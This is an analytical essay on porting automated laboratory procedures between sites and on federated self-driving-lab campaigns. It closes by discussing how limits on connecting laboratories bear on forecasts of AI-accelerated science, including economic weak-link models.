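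The score measures how faithfully a model translates the text, but not whether the text contains enough detail. *Universal Workflow Language and Software Enables Geometric Learning and FAIR Scientific Protocol Reporting* (2024) lists 20 questions that one written chemical synthesis leaves unanswered. They include what kind of container held the solution, how the chemist mixed it, how fast one liquid dripped into another and which of the two was being cooled. Experienced chemists might answer these from habit, but their answers might differ. A model that translates the text perfectly would still have to guess the dripping rate or leave it unspecified.

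The Korean system also separates automated steps from those left to people, which include diluting reagents, standards and samples. In the dose-response assay, laboratory B's error arises during dilution.

Choi and colleagues ran two of their translations on the real platform. The first was a single dispensing step followed by a wait. The second was a Bradford assay, which uses a dye to measure protein, on five batches of serum from unborn calves. The robot completed every step, and absorbance rose steadily across five standards from 5 to 25 micrograms of protein per millilitre. The group had meant to dilute the serum samples into that range, but they came out between 2.2 and 4.5, all below the weakest standard. Their concentrations therefore depend on extending the calibration line beyond its tested range. The translation was correct, but a careful analyst would probably repeat the measurement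 with less dilution.

Choi and colleagues propose moving a procedure to another platform by replacing only the fixed rules and keeping the structured list of steps. The design is sensible, and a coding agent could probably write many of the new rules. Choi and colleagues have not yet tried it on a second platform or compared the robot's protein values with those obtained by hand.

### Robot arms in a second laboratory

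Tasks such as opening an incubator or removing a bottle cap need a different kind of transfer, because the robot has to adjust to where objects are and how they look. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to do this. One was a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The other was a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, which looked at the local set-up and wrote its own control programs.

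Oikawa and colleagues gave the agent a kit that any laboratory could assemble. The kit specifies a robot arm, an incubator, a reagent bottle and a Petri dish, and includes basic control code, a file of written advice and 15 recorded demonstrations of each task. The scientist only has to type an instruction such as "Lift the bottle cap." For comparison, the group trained the policy on 25 demonstrations from laboratory X and used it in both X and Y.

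| | Laboratory X | Laboratory Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | String-driven, designed at New York University | The arm maker's own |
| Cameras | 2 | 3 |
| Trained policy removes cap | Yes | No |
| Coding agent removes cap | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's time to first grasp | 62 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Coding agent opens incubator door | Yes | No |

The laboratories also differed in lighting, bench colour and the positions of the arm and equipment. In laboratory Y, the agent first wrote a program to find the white cap above the bottle's magenta liquid. It then moved the arm slightly in three directions and measured how the camera images changed, so it could convert an error in the image into a movement in millimetres. Its first three attempts to grip the cap missed, which it detected because the gripper closed completely without resistance. It then turned the arm to a better angle and gripped the cap.

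Laboratory X's gripper couldn't measure resistance, so the agent there relied on images and on how far the jaws had closed. It also simulated each movement to check for collisions, whereas in Laboratory Y the agent stopped the arm if the load on a joint became too high. The two laboratories started with the same kit but ended up with different programs. This is good evidence for the view that agents can make agreement on software less important.

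The comparison favours the agent, though, because the agent had most of an hour to practise in laboratory Y, while the policy had no training there. The policy was trained with X's gripper, and the different gripper in Y may have been enough to make it fail. If the group had recorded a few demonstrations in Y and retrained the policy, it might have worked there too. The agent's practical advantage is that a biologist using it doesn't need to collect those demonstrations.

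Opening the incubator door was harder. In laboratory X, the agent repeatedly failed to hold the recessed handle because it was judging the door's angle from shadows. It eventually opened the door by measuring the angle with a depth camera, and could then repeat the task in under three and a half minutes. In laboratory Y, the agent did not open the door, but it failed safely. It judged the camera's alignment unreliable, stopped before touching the door and returned the arm to its starting position.

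The agent succeeded in three of the four combinations of these two tasks and two laboratories. Each combination involved only one adaptation process, with several attempts, which is too little evidence to predict how often the kit would work in a third laboratory. Both sites used the same models of arm, bottle and incubator, so the kit standardises much of the hardware and the agent has to handle the rest. Nobody has yet used the kit for a complete cell-culture experiment, so these tests don't show whether cells grown in X and Y would give the same result.

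### Repeating published findings with a robot

A laboratory can also test a published finding without copying the original procedure. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues did this with Eve, a robot system for drug research, in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (2022). Software searched 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted about 36,000 statements that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. The group selected 74 of these statements and tested them on two types of breast cancer cell, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231.

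Roper and colleagues define "repeatable", "reproducible" and "robust" more narrowly than is standard. They call a statement repeatable if at least one of their two teams found a significant change, in either direction, in at least one cell type. It is reproducible if the change also matches the paper's in direction and cell type, and robust if it matches in direction but occurs in a different cell type.

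| Outcome | Statements, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Repeatable | 43 |
| Reproducible | 6 |
| Robust | 16 |
| Reproducible or robust | 22 |

The six is less discouraging than it looks because most of the 43 repeatable statements could not have met the strict definition. All six involved MCF7 cells, and only 19 of the 43 came from work on those cells. However, each statement had up to four chances to count as repeatable, with two teams and two types of cell. If no drug had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 14 of the 74 statements would still count as repeatable, and about seven of those would match the published direction. The actual number of matches was 22, well above the seven expected by chance, but some of the 22 are probably luck.

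How often the two teams agreed is more relevant to porting. They used the same robot in the same laboratory, months apart, with closely related procedures. Both teams found a significant change in the same type of cell for only two of the 43 statements. In one, the drug SAHA lowered the activity of the gene CCND1 in both types of cell, as published. In the other, the change went in the opposite direction from the paper, which had studied a variant of the gene. A team that finds no significant change doesn't contradict one that does, especially with few repeats. Still, the teams could rarely confirm each other's results, and incompatible equipment can't explain that.

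Roper and colleagues list several possible reasons why a published result failed to reproduce. Cells sold under one name change genetically as laboratories grow them, so the MCF7 cells Roper's team used may have differed from those in the papers. Some papers measured a gene's protein, while Eve measured the gene's activity, and the two don't always rise and fall together. They say they tested the findings rather than the original procedures because many published procedures are too incomplete for even a person to repeat reliably.

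Robots could make this kind of checking much more common. The 74 tests took about 18 months, but the group estimates that it could test the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. A project that repeated cancer studies by hand cost $52,574 per completed paper, although that included repeating each paper's main results and corresponding extensively with the original scientists.

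However, laboratories that all bought the same robot could, like customers of a shared facility, get matching results only because they used the same equipment. Ross King, one of Roper's co-authors, warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AI scientists could "automate error". Laboratories could guard against this by repeating a procedure first on the same model of equipment and then on different equipment. A failure in the first stage would suggest that the written procedure is incomplete or that materials differ. A failure in the second would suggest that the result depends on the machine. The first stage is easier when laboratories have the same equipment, but the second requires a variety of machines, and therefore interfaces that work with all of them.

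### Which failures a better interface would have prevented

The published cases probably make porting look easier than it is, because a laboratory that gives up after a month usually has nothing to publish. Suppose 20 laboratories try to port a procedure and eight succeed. If six of the successes but only one of the 12 failures reach a journal, the published success rate would be 86%, while the real one is 40%. Even in the published cases, results often disagreed when the software worked.

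| Failure | Would a better interface have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Two robots added different amounts of water | Perhaps, if the robots could measure and report what they added |
| Crystallisation recovered 87% or 47% | No, but it could have warned that the techniques differed |
| Protein samples fell below the weakest standard | Yes, with an automatic check of the range |
| Trained policy could not remove the cap in laboratory Y | No |
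| Agent could not open the incubator in laboratory Y | Yes, if the incubator had a motorised door |
| Two teams with one robot rarely confirmed each other | No |

The incubator is the clearest case for interoperability. If it had a motorised door that opened on command, laboratory Y would not need a dexterous arm or an hour of an agent's time. The incubator was made for people, which is the only reason the failure looks like a problem of robot skill.

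More informative commands would help more with the chemical failures than a larger set of commands would. Canty and Abolhasani recommend that a machine report what it did, just as a technician asked to weigh out 100 milligrams writes down 98.7. They also recommend allowing procedures to specify the acceptable error. Laboratory A could then request 5 microlitres to within 2%, and laboratory B's robot could reject the request if its known error were 4%. This works only if B has measured the error, because a robot that reports the requested volume as the volume delivered would pass the check.

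They also propose that procedures stop treating different techniques as the same operation. A procedure could specify transfer by pipette, so that nobody substitutes a pump or a machine that ejects droplets with sound. Each restriction makes agreement more likely but reduces the number of laboratories that can run the procedure. If A's chemists knew that crystallisation technique changed the yield, they could specify the technique that gave 87%, but a laboratory without the right equipment would have to buy it or develop its own step. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* mentions a compromise that chemists have begun to use, in which a shared procedure includes a record of how each version has been validated. Laboratory B could then check before starting whether anybody had made the procedure work on equipment like its own.

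Any such record will omit some differences because nobody suspects that they matter. Alampara and colleagues call these hidden variables and give the example of seasonal changes in a laboratory's air, which chemists rarely control and tend to mention only in private. A procedure developed in a dry winter may fail in a humid summer, even in the same room. Designers can't include a field for a condition they never thought of, but instruments could log temperature and humidity with every run by default. Laboratory B could then compare its conditions with A's when their results differ.

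## What happens when several laboratories share one campaign or its data

Laboratories can work together even if none of them could run another's procedure. In a federated campaign, several laboratories split one series of experiments and use the shared results to decide what to do next. One laboratory might make a molecule and another measure it, so they have to agree about samples and results but not about every step at the bench.

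Groups of laboratories have shared campaigns or data in research on laser materials, a common organic reaction and battery electrolytes. Each group went ahead without a universal standard, but had to build much of the link between its laboratories itself.

### Laser materials from five laboratories

An organic solid-state laser amplifies light with carbon-based molecules instead of an inorganic crystal. Scientists had tested only 10 to 20 new materials for these lasers in the previous few decades, according to the Acceleration Consortium's 2024 announcement of the *Science* paper "Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery". The Toronto-based consortium led a search with laboratories in Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. In two months, they made and tested over 1,000 candidates and found 21 top performers.

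The chemists standardised the molecules more than the machines. They assembled every candidate from ready-made building blocks, using the same kind of reaction to join them, so a laboratory that could join one pair of blocks could probably join many others without a new procedure. A fairly small set of blocks can produce a very large number of molecules. For example, three positions with 54 options each would give 157,464 combinations, and the real search covered more than 150,000 molecules.

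A cloud-based planner received results from all the sites and kept updating its list of the most promising molecules. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, one of the project's leaders, told Chemistry World that a laboratory with free capacity could take the next experiment from the list. This kept sites from making the same molecule or having to wait for the slowest site.

Laboratories that share a campaign can lose a lot of time by waiting for one another. Suppose three laboratories need two, three and seven days for a batch. If they all wait for the slowest before starting the next round, they finish 18 batches in 42 days. If each continues at its own pace, they finish 41, but the planner has to choose new experiments without the results of those still running. A common solution is to treat the predicted result of an unfinished experiment as if it were real, so that the planner doesn't send a nearly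 identical molecule to another site.

Some laboratories prepared parts of molecules and shipped them to others for further synthesis and analysis. For the final tests, the team made larger amounts in Vancouver and sent them to Japan, where the laser devices were built and measured. Shipping a sample avoids some of the problems of porting, because the receiving laboratory needs to know what the sample contains and how pure it is, but doesn't need the sender's robot or drivers.

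The sites still needed shared software. Zhu and colleagues identify the orchestration software as ChemOS 2.0, which controls devices through SiLA 2. SiLA 2 can send commands to an instrument, but it doesn't assign molecules to laboratories or determine where results are stored. The project's public code, Strieth-Kalthoff and Hao's *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop (ACDC) Discovery of Organic Laser Materials*, includes a planning library and a database interface for these tasks.

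The two-month campaign came late in a much longer project. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the consortium's director, started thinking about it in 2018 and in 2024 described it as six years old. The campaign therefore took less than 3% of that time. Integration took only part of the rest, which also included choosing the problem, designing the Toronto laboratory and starting to commercialise the results. Even so, two months is a misleading estimate of the time five laboratories need to organise and complete such a search.

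Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who was not involved, praised how the team handled the obstacles to a distributed campaign. He thought the next steps were to build more fully functional self-driving laboratories, of which a "handful" existed, and to automate a wider range of reactions. Better links between laboratories would not achieve either.

### One reaction in Cambridge and Singapore

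Two laboratories can also divide a campaign by running the same kind of experiment in parallel, instead of specialising as the laser teams did. In *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories*, Bai, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) did this with robots in Cambridge and Singapore. They wanted a high yield and low material cost for a well-known reaction between benzaldehyde and acetone. The planner could change the amounts of acetone and sodium hydroxide catalyst, the temperature, and the time in the reactor.

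The two set-ups had their most important equipment in common but differed in how they supplied chemicals and analysed the product. Both used high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates a mixture and records each component as a peak.

| | Cambridge | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps and reactor | Vapourtec R2 and R4 | Vapourtec R2 and R4 |
| Supply of chemicals | Liquid handler | Bottles attached to the pumps |
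| HPLC maker | Shimadzu | Agilent |
| Time per analysis | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Reference compound | Biphenyl | Naphthalene |

These differences would make the raw peaks hard to compare, so software first converted the peaks into yields. The sites exchanged information through a knowledge graph, a database that records facts as linked statements in a formal vocabulary. A record could link a run to its temperature, chemicals and yield. Small programs at each laboratory checked the graph for jobs, ran the equipment and wrote the results back.

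This arrangement also reduced a permission problem. In the group's experience, IT staff may object to making laboratory equipment reachable through the university's firewall. A program inside the laboratory can fetch jobs, so the equipment doesn't have to accept commands directly from outside.

Before the campaign, the group checked that both sites gave consistent results under two control conditions. The linked laboratories then completed 65 runs in three days and reached a best yield of 93%. People prepared the starting materials and maintained the equipment, while robots carried out the experiments.

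After about ten hours, Singapore's HPLC failed. The reference compound's peak moved, so the software picked the wrong peak and the calculated yield exceeded 3,500%. The planning software excluded the impossible value, and an email alerted a developer. Singapore left the campaign and Cambridge continued. If both sites started together and the campaign ran without a break, Singapore took part for about a seventh of it.

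A less obvious error got through in one Cambridge run. A small shift made the software miss the product's peak and record a yield of 0%, which the planner used as a real result. A false zero can make a planner avoid a good region, and in a shared campaign it misleads every laboratory. This one did no lasting damage because other runs were better even after its yield was corrected.

Bai, Mosbach and colleagues say the collaboration sped up progress, but they don't compare it with a campaign run by Cambridge alone. Their stronger result is that the campaign continued after losing a site. It ended because improvement had levelled off and other projects needed the equipment. They don't say how long the link took to build, though they acknowledge the initial effort of creating the shared vocabulary.

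### FINALES and the battery electrolytes

*Brokering between tenants for an international materials acceleration platform* (Vogler, Busk and colleagues, 2023) describes the first campaign of the European FINALES project. Over two weeks, partners in five countries studied electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge inside a battery. A laboratory in Ulm mixed and measured the liquids, the software company Dassault Systèmes simulated them, and a planner at the Technical University of Denmark chose what to test. Other partners prepared the vocabularies and data interfaces. Only Ulm did physical experiments, so this campaign couldn't test whether two laboratories would measure the same value.

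The FINALES server works like a noticeboard. The planner posts a request for a density measurement, and Ulm's software picks it up when the equipment is free and later posts the result. The partners never communicate directly, so if one goes offline, its requests stay in the queue and the others carry on. Ulm doesn't need to know why somebody wants the measurement, so several planners with different aims could use the same laboratory.

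Requests and results use the same form. A field called "pending" is true for a request and false for a result, and another field marks failures. People can also read and fill in the form, so a laboratory can join before it has automated everything. During the first campaign, people posted requests by hand whenever the planner wasn't running. The planner, the simulations and the Ulm laboratory ran together without human help for about 4.5 hours, or just over 1% of the two weeks.

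#### Requests the laboratory could not fulfil

The Ulm robot often aimed for a mixture quite different from the one the planner had requested. The planner described each mixture by its proportions of molecules, but the robot worked with volumes of four stock solutions. These solutions couldn't be combined to make every mixture the planner could request, so the robot's software chose the closest one available.

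This was a failure of interoperability even though every message arrived in the correct format. The planner could have chosen a mixture the robot was able to make if it had received a description of the instrument's limits, such as the one Zhu and colleagues propose for LAP. Without that description, the software at least has to report which mixture the robot made. Otherwise, the planner may record the result under the requested mixture and base later choices on incorrect data.

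The choice of goal caused a separate problem. The planner was set to raise viscosity while lowering density, but the two rose together in the measurements, with a correlation of 0.91, so it could not improve both much at once. This mattered little because the group intended the run to demonstrate the link between laboratories, not to find a better battery. In a real search, the same goal would have limited the results even if the laboratories had communicated perfectly.

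#### A second campaign on the same framework

The partners used FINALES again for a larger study, described in *Autonomous Battery Optimization by Deploying Distributed Experiments and Simulations* (Vogler, Steensen and Ramírez, 2024). The campaign varied the electrolyte to improve its conductivity and the lifetime of coin cells. It recovered known trends in conductivity and studied the electrolyte and whole cells at the same time, which required laboratories that could assemble and test cells as well as mix electrolytes.

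Each partner kept control of its own hardware and software, which *Autonomous Battery Optimization* presents as a distinctive feature of the system. This probably makes an institution more willing to join, because it can decline or delay requests and doesn't have to give anyone else access to its machines. But a campaign that depends on voluntary participation can lose a laboratory at short notice, as happened when the equipment in Cambridge and Singapore was needed elsewhere.

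### A shared format, a shared meaning and a comparable value

The FINALES group had a strict format, but its scientists still needed long discussions about how to fill in the fields. Laboratories that agree on what a number means may still get different values because of their equipment or how each site does the work.

In the Cambridge–Singapore campaign, for example, the format and meaning of the material costs were clear, but the group could not compare them directly with those in an earlier study of the same reaction because it had bought chemicals from different suppliers at different prices. It could compare waste and productivity only after scaling them to the same injected volume of benzaldehyde. A shared vocabulary makes such an adjustment easier to describe, but a chemist still has to realise that it is needed.

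Differences in measurement are harder to correct. *The Digital Lab Framework as part of The World Avatar* (Rihm, Bai and colleagues, 2023) warns that scientists often treat results as the truth without allowing for uncertainty from a particular set-up. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2025) write that differences in procedures, surroundings and calibration create systematic variation that current systems cannot reconcile automatically.

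#### How far a reference sample can correct a site effect

Statisticians call a systematic difference between laboratories a site effect. To correct for it, each laboratory usually measures the same reference and adjusts its other results accordingly. This works well if the effect is the same for every sample, but it often varies from sample to sample.

In the dose-response assay, laboratory B's liquid handler picks up 10% too little liquid at each step of a threefold dilution. Suppose the highest dose is 10,000 nanomolar and both laboratories test a reference drug with a true EC50 of 100 nanomolar. Laboratory A measures 100 and B measures 132, so B could divide all its results by 1.32.

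| Drug | True EC50 (nanomolar) | B's result | After dividing by 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 132 | 100 |
| Weaker drug | 1,000 | 1,151 | 872 |
| Stronger drug | 10 | 15.2 | 11.5 |

The correction is exact for the reference drug but wrong for the others. The weaker drug goes from about 15% too high to 13% too low, and the stronger one remains too high, by about 15%. A single factor can't fix both because the error grows with every dilution, and the weaker drug reaches its EC50 after about two dilutions, the reference after four and the stronger drug after six.

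On a logarithmic scale, B's results and the true values lie on a straight line:

log(B's EC50) = a + b × log(true EC50)

Two reference drugs of different strength are enough to find a and b, and the resulting correction works for all three drugs in the table. But two points always fit a straight line, even if the real relationship is curved, so B would need a third reference to test the correction.

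The two control conditions in Cambridge and Singapore have the same limitation. They could reveal a large disagreement between the sites, but not establish how well the sites agreed across four variables. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues say that two controls may be too few for complex reactions and suggest further checks between sites. These checks take machine time, and laboratories have to repeat them if an instrument drifts or a new site joins.

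References also can't correct every result. If B's reader saturates, different strong signals all give the same maximum reading, and no later adjustment can separate them. If the cells at B have changed genetically, they may respond normally to the reference drug but not to a new one. In both cases, a well-designed data file would help scientists find the cause, but it wouldn't make the values comparable.

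### When another laboratory's results help a planner

A planner can sometimes use another laboratory's results without first adjusting them to match its own. Multi-task Bayesian optimisation fits one statistical model to two or more related sets of experiments and estimates how strongly their results are correlated. If laboratory A has found a high yield at some temperature, the model raises its prediction for laboratory B by an amount that depends on how closely their past results agreed.

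Suppose that before any experiment, the model predicts a 60% yield in both laboratories with an uncertainty of 10 points. A then measures 80%, with negligible random error. If the correlation between the laboratories is ρ, the new prediction for B and its uncertainty are

prediction = 60 + ρ × (80 − 60)

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between A and B | Prediction for B | Uncertainty |
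|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 78% | 4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 70% | 8.7 points |
| 0 | 60% | 10 points |

At a correlation of 0.9, A's experiment removes more than half of the uncertainty about B. At 0.5 it removes only 13%, so B has to explore nearly as much as before. A constant difference between sites does little harm in this method. If B's yields are always 10 points lower than A's, the best conditions are the same at both sites, and the model only has to estimate the offset.

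The method needs enough shared conditions to estimate the correlation. Two are not enough, because any two pairs of different values have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A new laboratory therefore has to use some of its first experiments to find out how far to trust the old data.

Simply pooling the results is riskier. Suppose laboratory A has run condition X nine times with an average yield of 80%. In laboratory B, condition X gives 70% and condition Y gives 74%. A planner that pools all results for X and picks the higher average will keep choosing X in B until the 14th run there, when the pooled average falls below 74%. Without A's data, it would have preferred Y after trying each condition once.

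Real planners also account for uncertainty and would usually explore more than this simple one. But the planner in the first FINALES campaign did pool its data, treating simulated and measured values as equivalent, although a simulation can be wrong in ways that repeating it won't reveal. A multi-task model could have estimated how far to trust the simulations for each property that Ulm also measured.

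Results from other sources can save a lot of work if they are used well. But the tenfold saving in Adesiji and colleagues' review came from simulated results, so it doesn't establish how much another laboratory's measurements would save. Those measurements may be more realistic than a simulation, or they may include an effect specific to that laboratory, which the planner then treats as part of the chemistry.

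### Who has reused the links and the data

FINALES is the clearest case of reuse, because the partners applied the same approach to a second, more demanding campaign. The evidence that laboratories reused the laser campaign's software is weaker. A third-party record of Strieth-Kalthoff and Hao's code lists one fork (a public copy that another developer can modify) and no updates for over two years. Laboratories may have reused parts of the code privately or kept using ChemOS separately, so the record doesn't prove that the link was abandoned.

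*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a further use of the laser project's data. An AI agent took the published catalogues of molecular fragments, worked out how the fragments join, and ran a new search. In place of laboratory measurements, it used quantum-chemical calculations that need little computing power. The agent needed neither the five laboratories nor the software that had connected them. Its candidates still need physical tests, but the work shows how data can remain useful after a campaign ends.

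Newer proposals would keep laboratories connected between campaigns. *Physical AI* (2026) describes InternLab, a design for a network in which AI agents find and combine the capabilities of different institutions. Safety would be controlled at each device and scheduling at each site, while agents in the cloud would plan the longer research programme. Each institution would also receive credit for its contribution.

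Such a network would be most valuable if linking laboratories remains slow. Suppose linking a group of laboratories takes ten months and each campaign takes two. Five campaigns would take 60 months if each needed a new link, but only 20 if the group reused one. If coding agents cut the linking to one month, the totals would be 15 and 11 months, so reuse would save four months instead of 40.

These figures assume that the old link can be reused as it is. A new partner may bring an instrument with different limits, and a new reaction may need different controls. Coding agents could write most of the software for either change, but the partners would still have to run the controls and agree on what the results mean.

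## What this implies for forecasts of automated experimental research

Most forecasts of AI in science predict when an AI system will be able to do a certain kind of research. The effect on experimental work also depends on how many laboratories can use the system, which few forecasters model. If it takes months to port a procedure or link several sites, a forecast can be right about what AI can do but years too early about that effect.

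### Ability and spread in the main forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast for biology in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that "powerful AI" would let biologists make 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). The 5–10 years begin only once such AI exists, so if it arrived at the start of 2028, they would end between 2033 and 2038.

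Shimabukuro (2026), writing with ChatGPT's help, points out that Amodei's essay allows for delays from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials. Amodei was also very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one. But he forecasts biology as a whole and doesn't separately estimate how long a method takes to spread from one laboratory to others.

Such an estimate would matter because the number of useful results per year depends on how many projects run at once, how long each takes and how many succeed. Suppose AI halves the length of a project and doubles the share that succeed. To make progress ten times as fast, laboratories would still have to run 2.5 times as many projects at once. If trials and animal studies stay slow, laboratories would need to run even more. Many of those projects would have to take place in laboratories that aren't automated today.

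Amodei's later statements are mostly about AI itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the essay as a warning about imminent risks. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also centres on AI that automates AI research by writing code. All of these forecasts could come true while most laboratories still ran their experiments by hand.

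Ross King's survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, discusses a longer-term target, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. King thinks progress is ahead of schedule and says the central problem is integrating machine learning, logic, simulation and robotics in one AI scientist. But a single laboratory could solve that problem with a system that no other laboratory could run.

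The US government's Genesis Mission comes closer to setting a target for how widely automated experimentation should spread. It began with an executive order in November 2025 and brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific AI models, datasets and automated equipment. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that autonomous laboratories are one of its 26 national challenges and that about two dozen companies have joined. Its consortium has a working group on data integration and standards. The mission could still succeed among its members without helping anyone else, and the AISLE researchers warn that each large programme may build its own isolated system unless they all share interfaces.

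Economic forecasters model the spread of automation only in general terms. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, assumes that unautomated tasks hold back automated ones, but it represents this with a single fixed number and leaves out some obstacles, such as rules that forbid automating certain jobs. GATE covers the whole economy, so a forecaster can't use it to distinguish a shortage of good planners from a shortage of connected laboratories.

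### The weak-link argument

The assumption in GATE that some tasks hold back others has a longer history in economics. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use it to argue that AI will speed up growth only slowly. They treat tasks as complements, which means that doing more of one task can only partly make up for doing too little of another. In simple form,

output = (Σ wᵢ × xᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

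where xᵢ is how much of task i gets done compared with today, wᵢ is the task's weight (the weights add up to 1), and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even infinite amounts of all the others leave total output finite.

Suppose an experimental programme consists of planning, integration, running experiments and checking results, each with a weight of a quarter. Suppose also that AI makes planning 100 times as productive and integration ten times as productive, but leaves running and checking unchanged.

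| How easily tasks replace one another | Total output compared with today |
|---|---|
| Perfectly (σ is infinite) | 28 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 5.6 times |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.9 times |
| Not at all (σ approaches 0) | No change |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as the earlier one for how much a project speeds up when one stage does. Making planning 1,000 times as productive instead of 100 would still leave output at 1.9 times today's level. Doubling the productivity of running experiments would raise it to 2.5 times.

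Laboratories probably don't have a single value of σ. Better planning can replace many experiments, as the median sixfold saving in Adesiji and colleagues' review shows, so planning experiments and running them are partial substitutes. But no amount of planning can replace a measurement that confirms a new material exists. The weak-link argument is therefore stronger for verification than for the number of experiments.

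Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If laboratories are similar, automating a step that people still do by hand will usually help more than speeding up a step that robots already do. The estimate is preliminary, though, and rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks had been automated and when.

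In their simulations of the future, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains will come only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

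#### Objections to slow growth

People who expect faster growth often accept that weak links exist but think AI will remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario it discusses from Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

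Another objection is that a few remaining weak links needn't prevent a large one-off gain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues this with the same kind of formula. If machines do 90% of the tasks at almost no cost, everyone can move to the other 10%, which then have ten times as many workers. Output rises tenfold even if no task can substitute for another.

Shifting the time and money that AI saves to the remaining bottlenecks works only partly in a laboratory. A scientist who no longer has to write drivers can check results instead, and a group can spend the money it saves on a second furnace. But assigning more people to a 24-hour incubation can't shorten it. AI could therefore increase the number of parallel experiments much more than it speeds up a series in which each experiment depends on the last.

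### Why the pace of AI research doesn't carry over

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It collaborated with people on more than 90% of research but didn't work fully autonomously on any part of what Anthropic measured. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

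AI will probably take over laboratory science more slowly than AI research. Most experiments in AI research are programs. An agent can copy one to another computer, run it without a new driver and get the result as a number. Adding agents helps as long as there are processors for them. But the newer A-Lab has two furnaces, so 30,000 agents there would mostly be waiting to use one.

Waiting also limits how much faster thinking can speed up a search. Suppose a search takes 30 rounds, and a person needs an hour to analyse each result and choose the next experiment. An agent cuts that hour to a minute.

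| Experiment | Search with a person | Search with an agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute computer test | 35 hours | 5.5 hours | 6.4 |
| 21-hour furnace cycle | 660 hours | 630.5 hours | 1.05 |

Training a large AI model can also take weeks, but researchers can test many ideas on small models first. A heating cycle or a cell culture often has no small, fast version.

AI models also seem to improve fastest where a computer can check their answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for those conditions, but it also had too little older data to confidently rule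 out an acceleration. Work in a laboratory that can afford only a few samples may be more like that test than like ordinary programming.

Even in AI research, the share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Readers can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

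AI took part in more than 90% of research, yet progress only roughly doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become a constraint at Anthropic, even though the field has almost no physical equipment to connect. Laboratory scientists need the same review and also have to prepare samples, calibrate instruments and wait for reactions.

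Some progress in AI research carries over to laboratories, because drivers, orchestration software and data analysis are all code. A laboratory can benefit from a better coding agent as soon as it comes out, and the MHS pilots suggest the benefit is already large. A forecaster could reasonably apply the pace of AI research to these tasks, then estimate separately how fast bench work and checking will improve.

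### A forecast that can already be checked

The AISLE roadmap is a rare case where people set goals for connecting laboratories and later scored them in public. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues proposed 14 milestones in 2025. In July 2026 they rated six as partly achieved, seven as open and none as fully achieved. They rewrote the remaining one, which had named specific communication protocols, because researchers had since converged on MCP and Agent2Agent instead.

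The revised roadmap sets a first- or second-year target for each milestone, so the targets fall around July 2027 or July 2028. The table shows eight of the 14 milestones.

| Milestone | Score in July 2026 | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Common instrument interfaces | Partly achieved | 2027 |
| Complete workflows across institutions | Partly achieved | 2028 |
| National framework for instruments | Open | 2028 |
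| Language models that direct other scientific software, with checks | Partly achieved | 2027 |
| Standard interfaces for agents | Rewritten | 2027 |
| Shared data network | Open | 2028 |
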